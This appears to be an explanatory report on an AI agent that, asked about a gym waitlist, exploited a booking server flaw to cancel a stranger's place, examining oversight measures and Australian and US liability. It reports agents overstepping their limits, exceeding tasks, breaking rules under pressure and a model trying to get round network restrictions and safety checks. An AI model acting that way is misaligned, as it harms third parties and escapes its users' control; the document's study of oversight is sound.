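The inconvenience grows with the number of questions. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action in a simulated day spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That delay is tolerable for a gym booking, but an agent that runs hundreds of commands would need constant attention, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

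### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The company therefore arranged an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and answered permission requests. Once in each session, the organisers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command.

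Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent did early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support an automatic alternative. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline over a session, since the setting stayed the same throughout.

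In a survey of programmers for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One participant admitted there was "no way" to go through them all.

Some users stop reading entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

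Plain language and fewer requests seem to help, though not enough. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a fictional agent as it handled a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately, from a plain description, blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven actions. They usually refused to let the agent announce their trip publicly, but 88 per cent allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

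Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action outside its task, they approved it two times out of three. The group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. A rule to ask before cancelling anything would therefore have given Bird a chance to refuse, but he might still have approved the cancellation.

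None of the seven actions in Yan's experiment took anything from another person, so it cannot show how many people would approve a cancellation if the request said plainly that a stranger would lose a place.

How the user replies to an agent also affects how often it breaks rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), by the *Unfinished-Bench* team, tested agents on three tasks that they could not complete within the rules but were told to keep working on. Three openly available models broke a rule in 68.8 per cent of runs when they worked alone. The rate was similar, at 65.3 per cent, when a simulated user told the agent "I trust you". It fell to 41.7 per cent when the user instead asked at each stage whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

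Even that is a high rate, and few people would question an agent at every step of a gym booking. Bird might have done better to ask the agent, before it acted, how it would move him up the waitlist. People seem to look harder at plans than at single commands, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see.

### Restricted tools

A user can also remove the tools that make an unwanted action possible. Bird could have given his agent a small booking program that listed the classes open that day, reserved a place in his name and cancelled his own reservations. If the agent had no other way to reach the gym's server, this would have stopped both the early bookings and the cancellation, despite the server's flaws.

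Turning off the shell would have been easier but less certain to work. OpenClaw has a setting that blocks all commands on the user's computer, but the agent might still have sent its request through the browser. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 often got around broken web pages by running JavaScript, the programming language they use.

Limits on network access would not have helped much either. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* describes NemoClaw, software that blocks an agent from connecting to any unlisted server until the user approves. The agent could not have booked anything unless the gym's server was on the list, and once it was, NemoClaw would not have distinguished between making a booking and cancelling a stranger's place.

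Rules in code are much more dependable than rules in a prompt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports tests in which agents without rules in code broke rules that software could have enforced. This happened in 20 to 78 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the task. When code enforced the rules, the agents could not break them and were no less useful. But this works only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as "cancel only Bird's reservations", and a rule like "do not take unfair advantage of other members" is hard to write in code.

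Restricting the agent in this way would make it less flexible. Bird also used his agent for email, his calendar and restaurants, and each of these would need its own restricted tool. Somebody would have to write the tools and repair them whenever a website changed. Ready-made products do not yet appear to meet this need. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large shortcomings in usability, transparency and user control.

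### Separate accounts and logs

The May guidance recommends that every agent have its own identity, with only the access its task requires. In an office, for example, an agent might get an account that can read the shared calendar but not the payroll. The server can then refuse requests the agent isn't authorized to make, and it records the agent's actions separately from the user's.

A separate account would not have stopped the early bookings or the cancellation at the gym, because separate accounts work only if the server enforces the difference between them. Gyms also sell memberships to people, so Bird might have had to pay for a second one.

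Bird could have kept his agent logged out of the gym's site. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, mentions agents with a "logged out" mode that works without the user's credentials. Staying logged out would probably have prevented both problems, because the server presumably accepted changes only from members. The agent would also have been unable to book, so Bird would have had to press the button himself.

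A log of the agent's commands would have helped the booking provider find the displaced member if it had recorded the identifier of the cancelled place, though it would not have prevented the cancellation. The agencies recommend keeping logs where the agent cannot change them. Logging takes almost none of the user's time until something goes wrong, but the logs may contain private messages and passwords.

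Keeping notes on its own work can also affect an agent's behaviour. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, the researchers told agents to keep a running record of what they were doing, why, and what each decision was based on. With no user present, the rate of rule-breaking fell from 51.4 to 35.4 per cent. But one of the three models wrote the notes every time and still broke the rules as often as before, so note-keeping does not replace a limit in the software.

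### What OpenClaw and Anthropic changed

Both OpenClaw and Anthropic now offer automatic review, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and stops the risky ones. By June, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* included an "auto" setting, which runs commands on the user's permitted list at once and sends others to an automatic reviewer before falling back on asking a person. Users could still choose "full", which runs everything without asking.

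Anthropic announced on 7 August that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team subscribers from 14 August. The ABC reported the gym case three days after the announcement, so the case did not prompt the change. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The review is part of Anthropic's own apps, so it does not automatically protect someone who runs a Claude model inside OpenClaw, as Bird did.

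The reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The cancellation was all three, so a reviewer that understood the request should have blocked it. The early bookings are harder to spot because they look like ordinary reservations and a user can cancel them.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It also takes little of the user's time. When it blocks something, Claude usually looks for another route, and after three blocks in a row the software goes back to asking the user. At the gym, the trouble started when the agent looked for another route, but the automatic check would have reviewed that attempt too.

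Automatic review helps less if it only refers the decision to a person. In one of Yan's groups, a model selected which actions needed the user's approval. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but users approved 46 per cent of them.

Anthropic has also released newer models. On 24 July it published its assessment of Claude Opus 5, which it called its most aligned model so far on its automated tests. When the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that the model occasionally tried to get round network restrictions or safety checks and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task.

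A completion is a single reply from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If a task took 200 completions and the attempts were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 per cent would affect about 2 per cent of tasks. The real figure could be much lower, since Anthropic gave only an upper limit. That limit also comes from the company's own offices, where users are unusually likely to notice when the model does something odd.

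## Could the cancellation be a crime?

No outlet has reported a police investigation or a criminal charge over the gym cancellation. Still, anyone who runs an agent could face the question of whether they commit an offence when it changes a stranger's record. On the published facts, a prosecutor would struggle to show that Bird committed one, mainly because the relevant offences require a person to know that the change was unauthorised.

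Software cannot commit these offences. The ones in Australia's Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute, apply to "a person" with a particular state of mind, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. A court would have to decide what a human did, intended and knew.

Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that "nobody is quite sure" who is liable when an agent does this without instructions. Under Australian criminal law, however, no person committed the offence if no person had the required knowledge, even though somebody lost something.

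### How a user can cause what an agent does

Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through others. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a lawyers' guide to the Code, describes an English case from 1840. A mother gave her baby's nurse poison, saying it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but a five-year-old boy found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, because the law treated the boy's act as hers and she had intended the death.

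The Code's version of this rule covers someone who procures the conduct of "another person", so it does not easily fit an AI agent. The rule on accomplices has the same difficulty because it applies only if another person committed the offence, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *11.2 Complicity and common purpose*.

A prosecutor probably would not need either rule. Under the Code, a person causes an unauthorised change for the federal computer offences if their conduct "substantially contributes to it" (Federal Register of Legislation 2026, version dated 18 February). The change can also result "directly or indirectly" from something a computer does. A user who connects an agent to a gym account and asks about a better place contributes a good deal to what the agent does next. The definition does not require the user's conduct to be the only cause or the last one, though the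 user could argue that the real cause was the agent's unprompted choice of method.

Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers arguably contributed to the cancellation too. But the test for causation is so broad that most cases would depend on what the person intended and knew. Anthropic knew that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, but not that it was about to remove somebody from a gym waitlist.

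### The federal and Victorian offences

The federal offences come from the *Cybercrime Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation), which Parliament passed long before AI agents were on sale. According to AustLII's legal reference page *Computer-Based Crime*, the drafters kept the offences technology-neutral. Victoria's offences are also relevant because, according to the OECD, the gym is in Melbourne. Two law-firm guides, Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data* and MK Law Firm's *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Modification of Data to Cause Impairment?*, list elements for the Victorian offences that closely match the federal ones.

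| Federal offence | What the person must cause | Required state of mind | Maximum federal penalty | Victorian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 478.1 | Unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data | Intends the access or modification and knows that it is unauthorised | 2 years in prison | Section 247G |
| Section 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of any data held in a computer | Knows that it is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it impairs data | 10 years in prison | Section 247C |

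The same conduct can break both federal and state law. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Commonwealth offences*, a guide for judges, explains that a court cannot punish someone for the federal offence if the state has already prosecuted them under an equivalent law. The federal offences also have extended geographical reach, so they could still apply if the booking server was outside Australia.

### Whether the change was unauthorised

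Removing, altering or adding data all count as modification. The cancellation is therefore a modification whether the gym's server erased the displaced member's record or only marked it as cancelled.

The modification is unauthorised if the person "is not entitled to cause" it. The server's failure to check ownership does not prove entitlement, because a server can accept a request that the sender had no right to make. New South Wales has a nearly identical offence, and the law firm Armstrong Legal says courts there generally look at policy documents to decide what a person was allowed to do. At a gym, these would presumably be the membership terms and the booking rules. Nobody has published them, but they are very unlikely to let one member cancel another's place.

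It is less clear whether the early bookings could be a crime. A new booking adds data, so it is a modification too, but Bird was entitled to book classes in his own name. Much would depend on whether the gym's terms prohibited booking before the window opened or the app simply did not offer those dates.

### Whether a waitlist is restricted data

Section 478.1 protects only data "to which access is restricted by an access control system". The gym's waitlist was presumably behind a login, but the server apparently let any member cancel any place on it.

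The login is probably enough to meet the definition, because it is an access control system and the definition does not require one to work well or to separate one member's records from another's. AustLII gives a password as an example, and a Parliament of Australia summary labels the offence "Hacking password protected data". If weak controls did not count, people would often escape liability for this offence just because the controls they got past were weak.

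A defence lawyer could answer that the login restricted only outsiders, and that the agent was acting for a member whom the system had let in. The definition also refers to restricted access, and the app may show the waitlist to every member. The defence would be stronger if the server accepted cancellations from people who had not logged in, which the public accounts do not rule out.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, raised a similar worry before the law passed. Its *Commentary on the Cybercrime Bill 2001* blamed many security breaches on poor protection and faulty software, and compared the offence to charging someone who finds confidential information left in public. The comparison works better for reading a badly protected record than for deleting one, because someone who only reads a document leaves it where it was.

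### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

Under the *Criminal Code No. 12, 1995* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1995), a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A user can therefore intend a stranger to lose a place without wanting it, if they make the request while aware that it will have that effect.

Knowledge is harder to prove. *5.3 Knowledge*, a page of the Attorney-General's Department's guide, calls the requirement "uncompromising" because a person must be certain of a fact to know it. Someone who strongly suspects that an agent is breaking a gym's rules does not know it in this sense.

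Recklessness is a lower standard. According to the Attorney-General's Department's guide *5.4 Recklessness*, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably take it. The person must actually have noticed the risk, however obvious it was. The guide's example is a motorist who causes an explosion by lighting a cigarette while filling a car with petrol. The motorist had most likely not thought about the danger, and so was negligent at most.

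Both federal offences in the table require the user to know that the change is unauthorised, so being reckless about that is not enough. In section 477.2, recklessness is relevant only to whether the change would impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation.

Removing one person from a waitlist might meet that part of section 477.2. Nobody can look up a deleted record, and a waitlist is less reliable if it leaves out someone who should be on it. The prosecution also would not have to prove that any impairment happened. But the parliamentary summary gives malware as its example of the offence, and a defence lawyer could point out that the gym's list still worked without that person. A sentence near ten years would be very unlikely for a single waitlist place.

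The timing of the user's knowledge also matters. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW, the prosecution must prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the state of mind must exist when the part it relates to occurs. A user who learns of a cancellation only by reading about it afterwards did not know of it when it happened.

### The first request

A request to book a Pilates class is an ordinary use of a gym account. Bird had no reported reason to expect the agent to find a flaw, so he neither intended nor knew of an unauthorised change.

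A prosecutor might point to the broad permissions he had given the agent, which help to show that he contributed to what it did and might show that he accepted some risk. But they do not show that he knew it would break the gym's rules, and awareness of risk is not enough for either offence.

### The question about the waitlist

When Bird asked about the waitlist, he had already learned from the agent about its way round the booking window. He therefore knew that it would do things the gym did not allow, which makes this the hardest moment to judge.

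If he only wanted to know whether a move was possible, he did not intend any change to the list. If he meant the question as an order, he probably did, because the software could not move him to the top without altering data. Section 478.1 does not require a wish to harm anyone, so a prosecutor could rely on his wish to be moved.

The defence would have two good answers. First, the offence requires the person to intend the modification that took place, and Bird may not have had cancelling a stranger's place in mind. Second, he may have thought that the agent would find a permitted way to move him, perhaps by contacting the gym. The earlier discovery makes the second answer less believable, and a jury could treat it as evidence that he expected another trick, although expecting a trick is not the same as knowing that the agent would use one.

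His alarm at the cancellation, which NDTV reports, also helps him, although people can regret something they intended.

The exact wording of his question, which news outlets report differently, would matter a great deal in a real case.

### What the user does afterwards

Once the agent reported the cancellation, Bird knew what it had done. Knowing this afterwards could not make him guilty of the cancellation, but it would be relevant to whether anything he did next was a crime.

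Staying third on the waitlist would not modify any data. Under the Code, a failure to act counts only if the offence covers it or the person has a legal duty to act, so a user who kept the better position would probably not commit either offence. Using the flaw to make another early booking could be an offence, because each booking adds data and the user would now know about the flaw. But it would be one only if the user was not entitled to book that early and knew it.

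The Code also makes it a crime to possess data with the intention of using it to commit one of the more serious computer offences, including the one in section 477.2. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Data includes "information in any form", so a chat log that contained a working cancellation command might qualify. Somebody who kept the log to report the flaw would not have that intention.

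### A user who asks again

Suppose a different user moves from fourth to third in this way, then tells the agent to do the same to the next person. This user intends to cancel a stranger's place and knows that nobody has authorised it. If the waitlist counts as restricted data, the request meets every element of section 478.1, even though the agent writes the command.

The user might also be guilty of an attempt if the booking provider had repaired the server and it had rejected the command. Attempts are generally offences under the Code, and section 478.1 contains no exception.

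A vaguer request, such as "get me one place higher", would be harder to judge. Bird's agent had promised to leave other people's places alone, and a user might believe such a promise. If the agent broke the promise and the user made the same request a third time, a jury would have much more reason to conclude that the user knew what would happen.

### The comparison with United States law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires a defendant to have acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. The American law firm Alston & Bird published an advisory, *Autonomous Hacking*, on 30 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The advisory applies the Act's criminal provisions to three scenarios.

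If a user deliberately tells an agent to hack a system, the firm expects courts to treat the agent as the user's tool. This fits an older rule of American criminal law. According to *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, a person who has the required state of mind and uses a "non-human agent" to commit a crime is the principal offender. The user who asked for a second cancellation would be in this position.

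An executive order of June 2026 also directed the Department of Justice to prioritize enforcing existing cybercrime laws against intrusions that use AI and against the activity of autonomous agents. According to Alston & Bird, the order does not widen the CFAA, so prosecutors still have to prove the same things as before.

In the firm's next scenario, a vague instruction leads to unauthorised access. If the user knew that the agent was good at hacking, a court might have to consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to meet the Act's requirements on state of mind. This scenario is the closest to Bird's question about the waitlist, particularly if he meant it as a request.

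This argument would stretch the idea of knowledge a long way, since people can fail to foresee what they should have foreseen. Alston & Bird writes only that courts "may be asked" to consider it. The firm advises companies on these risks, so it has a commercial reason to mention every way a case might go against them.

In the remaining scenario, an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have anticipated. The firm's example is a security agent that has permission to test one network but breaks into somebody else's. The Act may prohibit this kind of intrusion, but criminal intent is much harder to prove. This scenario best fits the early bookings that may have followed Bird's first request, though booking through a member's own account is much milder than breaking into a network.

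### Wilful blindness and earlier warnings

US courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as having known it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and Alston & Bird cite the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* as an example. If a user suspects that an agent gets places by cancelling other people's, and tells it to leave the details out of its reports, a court could hold that the user knew about the cancellations.

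Australian law differs on this point. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Code's definition of knowledge is "clearly intended" to exclude wilful blindness. A prosecutor could still cite the instruction to leave out the details, but only as evidence that the user actually knew what the agent was doing.

In both countries, earlier warnings make it harder for a user to claim surprise. Alston & Bird's advice on unanticipated conduct assumes that the agent or model has no history of similar incidents. The firm lists ignoring warnings, disabling safety controls and knowingly granting excessive permissions among the facts that could change the outcome.

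Anthropic's published warning about Opus 4.6 is relevant to what Bird knew only if he had read it, and nobody has reported whether he had. The agent's message about the booking window was a more direct warning, because he certainly saw it. The message about the cancellation was even more direct, but it came too late to affect his state of mind when he asked about the waitlist.

Bird himself later warned others, writing in April that an agent with permission to do a task will often "discover paths you did not explicitly ask it to look for". Anyone who had written that would find it hard to tell a court that a second incident was a complete surprise. But a general expectation that agents will find unexpected routes is closer to recklessness than to knowledge of a particular cancellation.

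Alston & Bird recommend that companies keep records of an agent's instructions, permissions and actions. A complete log could help to convict or clear a user by showing whether they had asked for a cancellation or only asked a question.

No court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for an AI agent's autonomous hacking when Alston & Bird published its advisory on 30 July. A prosecutor may have filed such a case since then with little notice, but the coverage of the gym incident mentions none. The advisory's only example of a court applying the CFAA to an AI agent is a civil case, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

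## Who would owe the displaced member a remedy?

A civil claim would be easier to prove than a crime, because people can owe compensation for carelessness even if they did not know that a change was unauthorised. The displaced member would probably still receive very little, because a lost place on a gym waitlist is one of the harder kinds of loss to get compensation for under Australian law. Of the several parties that contributed to the cancellation, the gym is the most likely to owe something, because the member has a contract with it.

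No outlet has reported that the displaced member has made a claim, and they may not know they have one. Nobody appears to have contacted them, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The booking provider could probably have found them, since the agent gave Bird the member's account identifier.

### What the experts told reporters

Hayden Delaney, a technology and privacy partner at the law firm Thomsons, told the ABC that "only a legal person can be liable at law", which rules out the agent. According to The Next Web, he named the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system as possible defendants. The outcome would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. He called this an "unknown area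 of liability in Australia".

Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, gave the Guardian a firmer answer, which Amprazis (2026) relays in Greek in *Τελικά ποιος είναι υπεύθυνος για παράνομες πράξεις*. She thinks the law is clear, and that if an AI agent of hers harmed somebody, she would be responsible even without intending it, because the harm was foreseeable. The Greek verb for what she did with the agent usually means "develop", which would suggest that Anthropic or OpenClaw is responsible. But in AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*, a short English summary, she refers to the deployer, who would be Bird. According to the summary, developers could also be liable, depending on the circumstances.

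Paterson and Delaney agree that a person or company has to answer for the harm. Paterson treats the harm as foreseeable, while Delaney counts foreseeability among the questions a court has yet to settle. Paterson is right about the general rule, since negligence has never required an intention to harm. But Delaney's caution suits this case better, because no Australian court has applied the rule to an AI agent. In these outlets' reports, neither discusses whether courts compensate people for losing a waitlist place.

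### How courts have treated automated systems

Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a guide from an Australian law firm, advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their AI agents do. This is cautious advice to clients, and the firm knew of no Australian case on the point. The guide explains that employers are generally not liable for a worker who goes off "on a frolic of their own". That rule may not protect a user whose AI agent misbehaves, because the AI is neither an employee nor an "agent" in the legal sense of a person who acts for another.

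The best-known Australian decision on an automated system concerned the hotel-comparison site Trivago. The company told consumers that its site would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid per click, according to the regulator, the ACCC, in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*. Trivago's own data showed that the algorithm put a more expensive offer ahead of a cheaper one in 66.8 per cent of listings. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that the company had broken consumer law. Trivago lost its appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), and in 2022 the court imposed penalties of A$44.7 million.

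Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) goes too far in concluding from the Trivago case and some foreign cases that courts always hold the business that deployed an automated system responsible. Trivago broke the law by making claims that were misleading given how its algorithm worked, as SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020) explains. Bird had made no claims to the displaced member. The appeal decision binds individual Federal Court judges, and a Victorian court would normally follow it on the same consumer law, but it does not decide whether a private user must compensate a stranger.

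Australia's High Court also ruled in an operator's favour in *Google v ACCC* (2013), a decision that binds every Australian court. It held that Google had not itself engaged in misleading conduct when its search engine automatically displayed misleading advertisements, because advertisers had determined their content. Anthropic could argue that its model likewise only processed what a user had supplied, but Bird did not write the command that cancelled the place.

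An Australian court can draw on foreign rulings but does not have to follow them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether a mistake could undo currency trades that two computer programs had made at 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the code. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote an instruction to cancel a place. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court more recently held Google liable for its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own statements.

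California has written a similar principle into a statute. Its Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. The statute does not apply to an Australian claim about an Australian gym, but an Australian court would probably reject the same defence, because blaming the software would leave the injured person with nobody to sue.

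### The user

The member's claim against Bird would be in negligence. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act, the member would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and that a reasonable person in Bird's position would have taken precautions against it.

The best argument that Bird would owe the remedy is that he had given the agent broad permissions and it had warned him that it could get round the booking window. A reasonable person might then have told it to leave other members alone before asking about the waitlist. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued on X that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature of the site could do.

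The order of events could weaken this argument. The ABC's report, as Schneier quotes it, puts Bird's question before the agent's message about the cancellation. The Next Web interprets the same report to mean that the agent cancelled the place, unprompted, before he asked. The full log would show which happened first. If the cancellation did, Bird's question did not contribute to it, and the claim would rest on the permissions and on what he did after learning about the booking window.

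Even if Bird was careless, the member would have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damaged property. The consumer law would be little help, since Bird was booking a class for himself and not as a business.

A contract claim against Bird would probably fail, because he and the displaced member each had a contract with the gym but not with each other. A creative lawyer could cite *Clarke v Dunraven*, an English case from 1897 in which one yacht sank another at a club regatta. The House of Lords held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering under the club's rules, and that the owner at fault had to pay under those rules. The lawyer could argue that gym members make a similar contract by accepting the booking rules. A court would probably disagree, because people who join a gym do not usually think they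 are making promises to the other members. The gym could enforce its own terms against Bird, for instance by suspending him, but this would not compensate the member.

### The maker of the agent software

OpenClaw's developers had deliberately let the software run commands without asking for approval on a standard installation. The member could argue that this was careless, because the developers could have switched on the software's existing approval feature by default.

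The developers would answer that Bird chose to install the software, could have changed the setting, and had access to documentation that warned him. Those warnings would help both sides, because they are evidence that the developers foresaw trouble and that they took some care to prevent it.

A disclaimer in the software's licence might prevent Bird from recovering anything from the developers, but it would be a poor defence against the displaced member, who had not accepted any licence. As Astris Law points out, a contract between a supplier and its customer does not bind people who never agreed to it.

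Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it would not cover a lost waitlist place. The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers liable for safety defects in goods, including computer software, but only for injuries and certain damage to property. OpenClaw is also free, which may put it outside these rules.

### The model's developer

Anthropic knew more about the danger than anyone else. Two months before the booking, it had reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that AI developers, like makers of ordinary products, are responsible for preventing foreseeable harm through careful design, training and safeguards. A lawyer for the displaced member could argue that Anthropic sold the model despite having identified the fault.

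However, Anthropic supplied a general-purpose model, and somebody else's software connected it to a gym account at a user's request. A court might well hesitate to make the company liable to every stranger such an arrangement could affect. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers.

English lawyers have reached a view that also favours Anthropic. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it with a wider group of experts. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), careless users and companies that build narrow applications are more likely to be liable than the developers of the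 general models those applications use. The statement does not bind even English courts, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expects it to be highly influential. An Australian judge could treat it as a well-informed opinion about a related legal system.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* also points away from the developer. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. It held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

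The assistant the court examined sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's own computer then contacts Amazon. OpenClaw has a similar design. Anthropic's servers receive the conversation and return tool calls, and Bird's installation would have sent the request to the gym's server. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Bird, not Anthropic, would have accessed the booking system. But the judges left open the possibility of a different result for an agent with more autonomy, and Bird's agent chose by itself to cancel a place.

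The ruling would not bind an Australian court, and it is not final even in the United States. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August ruling therefore remains in place, and the case is back before the district court. The appeal dealt only with hacking laws and left claims in contract and negligence open. A displaced gym member could not have used the federal hacking law anyway, because it requires a loss of at least US$5,000 within a year.

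### The gym and the booking provider

The member's simplest claim is against the gym. If its terms promise to offer vacant places in waitlist order, it broke that promise when it allowed the person at the top to be removed from the list. The Australian Consumer Law also guarantees that a business will provide services with due care and skill, and the gym's terms cannot exclude this guarantee.

The gym would probably argue that it promised only a chance to join the queue. Its terms are not public, but they may well support that argument. The gym could also say that it took reasonable care by buying software from a major provider whose code it could not inspect. The member could reply that the gym chose to run its bookings through that provider and should be responsible for the provider's work. If the gym had to pay, it could try to recover the money under its contract with the provider.

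The evidence of carelessness is stronger against the booking provider. Its server checked ownership for reservations and waitlist entries but not for cancellations, according to a longer version of the agent's message quoted by The Next Web. The provider evidently knew that it needed to check ownership and how to do it, so the omission is hard to excuse.

The provider may have no contract with the member, though, unless the member accepted its terms when signing up for the app. Without a contract, the member would have to sue in negligence and would face the same difficulty recovering financial loss as in a claim against Bird.

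### What a waitlist place is worth

The displaced member lost only a chance to attend a class, which a court would recognise as a loss less readily than an injury or property damage. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, people in England can generally recover purely financial loss in negligence only if the defendant had a special relationship with them and had assumed responsibility towards them. Bird had no such relationship with the displaced member.

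Australian law is a little more generous. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm. Nearby growers' crops were healthy, but Western Australia banned potatoes grown close to an outbreak, so the growers lost a valuable market. The High Court let them claim from the company. It considered, among other things, whether the company knew of the risk to the growers and whether they could have protected themselves.

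The displaced member could rely on that decision to some extent against the booking provider, because they could not inspect the server or protect their own place, and the provider knew that members depended on the list. But the potato growers had lost a substantial part of their business, and no Australian court seems to have extended the principle to a loss as slight as a place in a queue.

A contract claim against the gym avoids most of this difficulty, because contract law can compensate a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman who had missed the final stage of a contest because the organiser did not give her proper notice. About 50 finalists were competing for 12 prizes, so she might well have won nothing. Australian courts accept the principle.

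The same method gives a tiny sum here. If a class costs A$30 and the person at the top of the waitlist has an 88 per cent chance of getting in, as in the earlier illustration, the lost chance is worth about A$26. A member who pays a flat monthly fee for unlimited classes might have lost no money. In a case about a cruise ship that sank during a holiday, the High Court allowed damages for disappointment where the contract's purpose was enjoyment. Any such damages for missing one Pilates class would be very small. Taking time off work for a hearing would probably cost the member more than they could win.

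A court order to restore the member's place would be useless once the class was over. The gym could offer the member a guaranteed place in another class, which would cost it almost nothing and would be a better remedy than any a court was likely to provide.

### If the agent had cancelled a medical appointment

If the agent had instead removed a patient from a specialist's waitlist, and the delay had allowed a treatable illness to cause lasting injury, the claim would be for personal injury, which courts routinely compensate. A user would also have to take more care, because the Wrongs Act requires courts to consider how serious the harm is likely to be when deciding what precautions were reasonable.

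| Possible defendant | Gym waitlist | Medical waitlist, if delay causes injury |
|---|---|---|
| User | Loss is probably not recoverable in negligence | Ordinary negligence claim, if the user should have foreseen the danger |
| Maker of the agent software | Product liability does not cover the loss | Product liability covers injury, but free software may fall outside it |
| Model's developer | Loss is probably not recoverable in negligence | Negligence is arguable, and product liability is too if an online model counts as goods |
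| Gym or clinic | Small contract claim | Strongest defendant, because a clinic owes its patients a duty of care |
| Booking provider | Careless, but the loss is probably the wrong kind | Serious negligence claim, since medical software can obviously affect health |

Manufacturers have a defence to product liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they supplied the goods. Anthropic would struggle to use this defence because it has itself described the model's tendency to take risky actions. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* explains that UK law similarly limits strict liability for defective products to death, personal injury and damage to private property.

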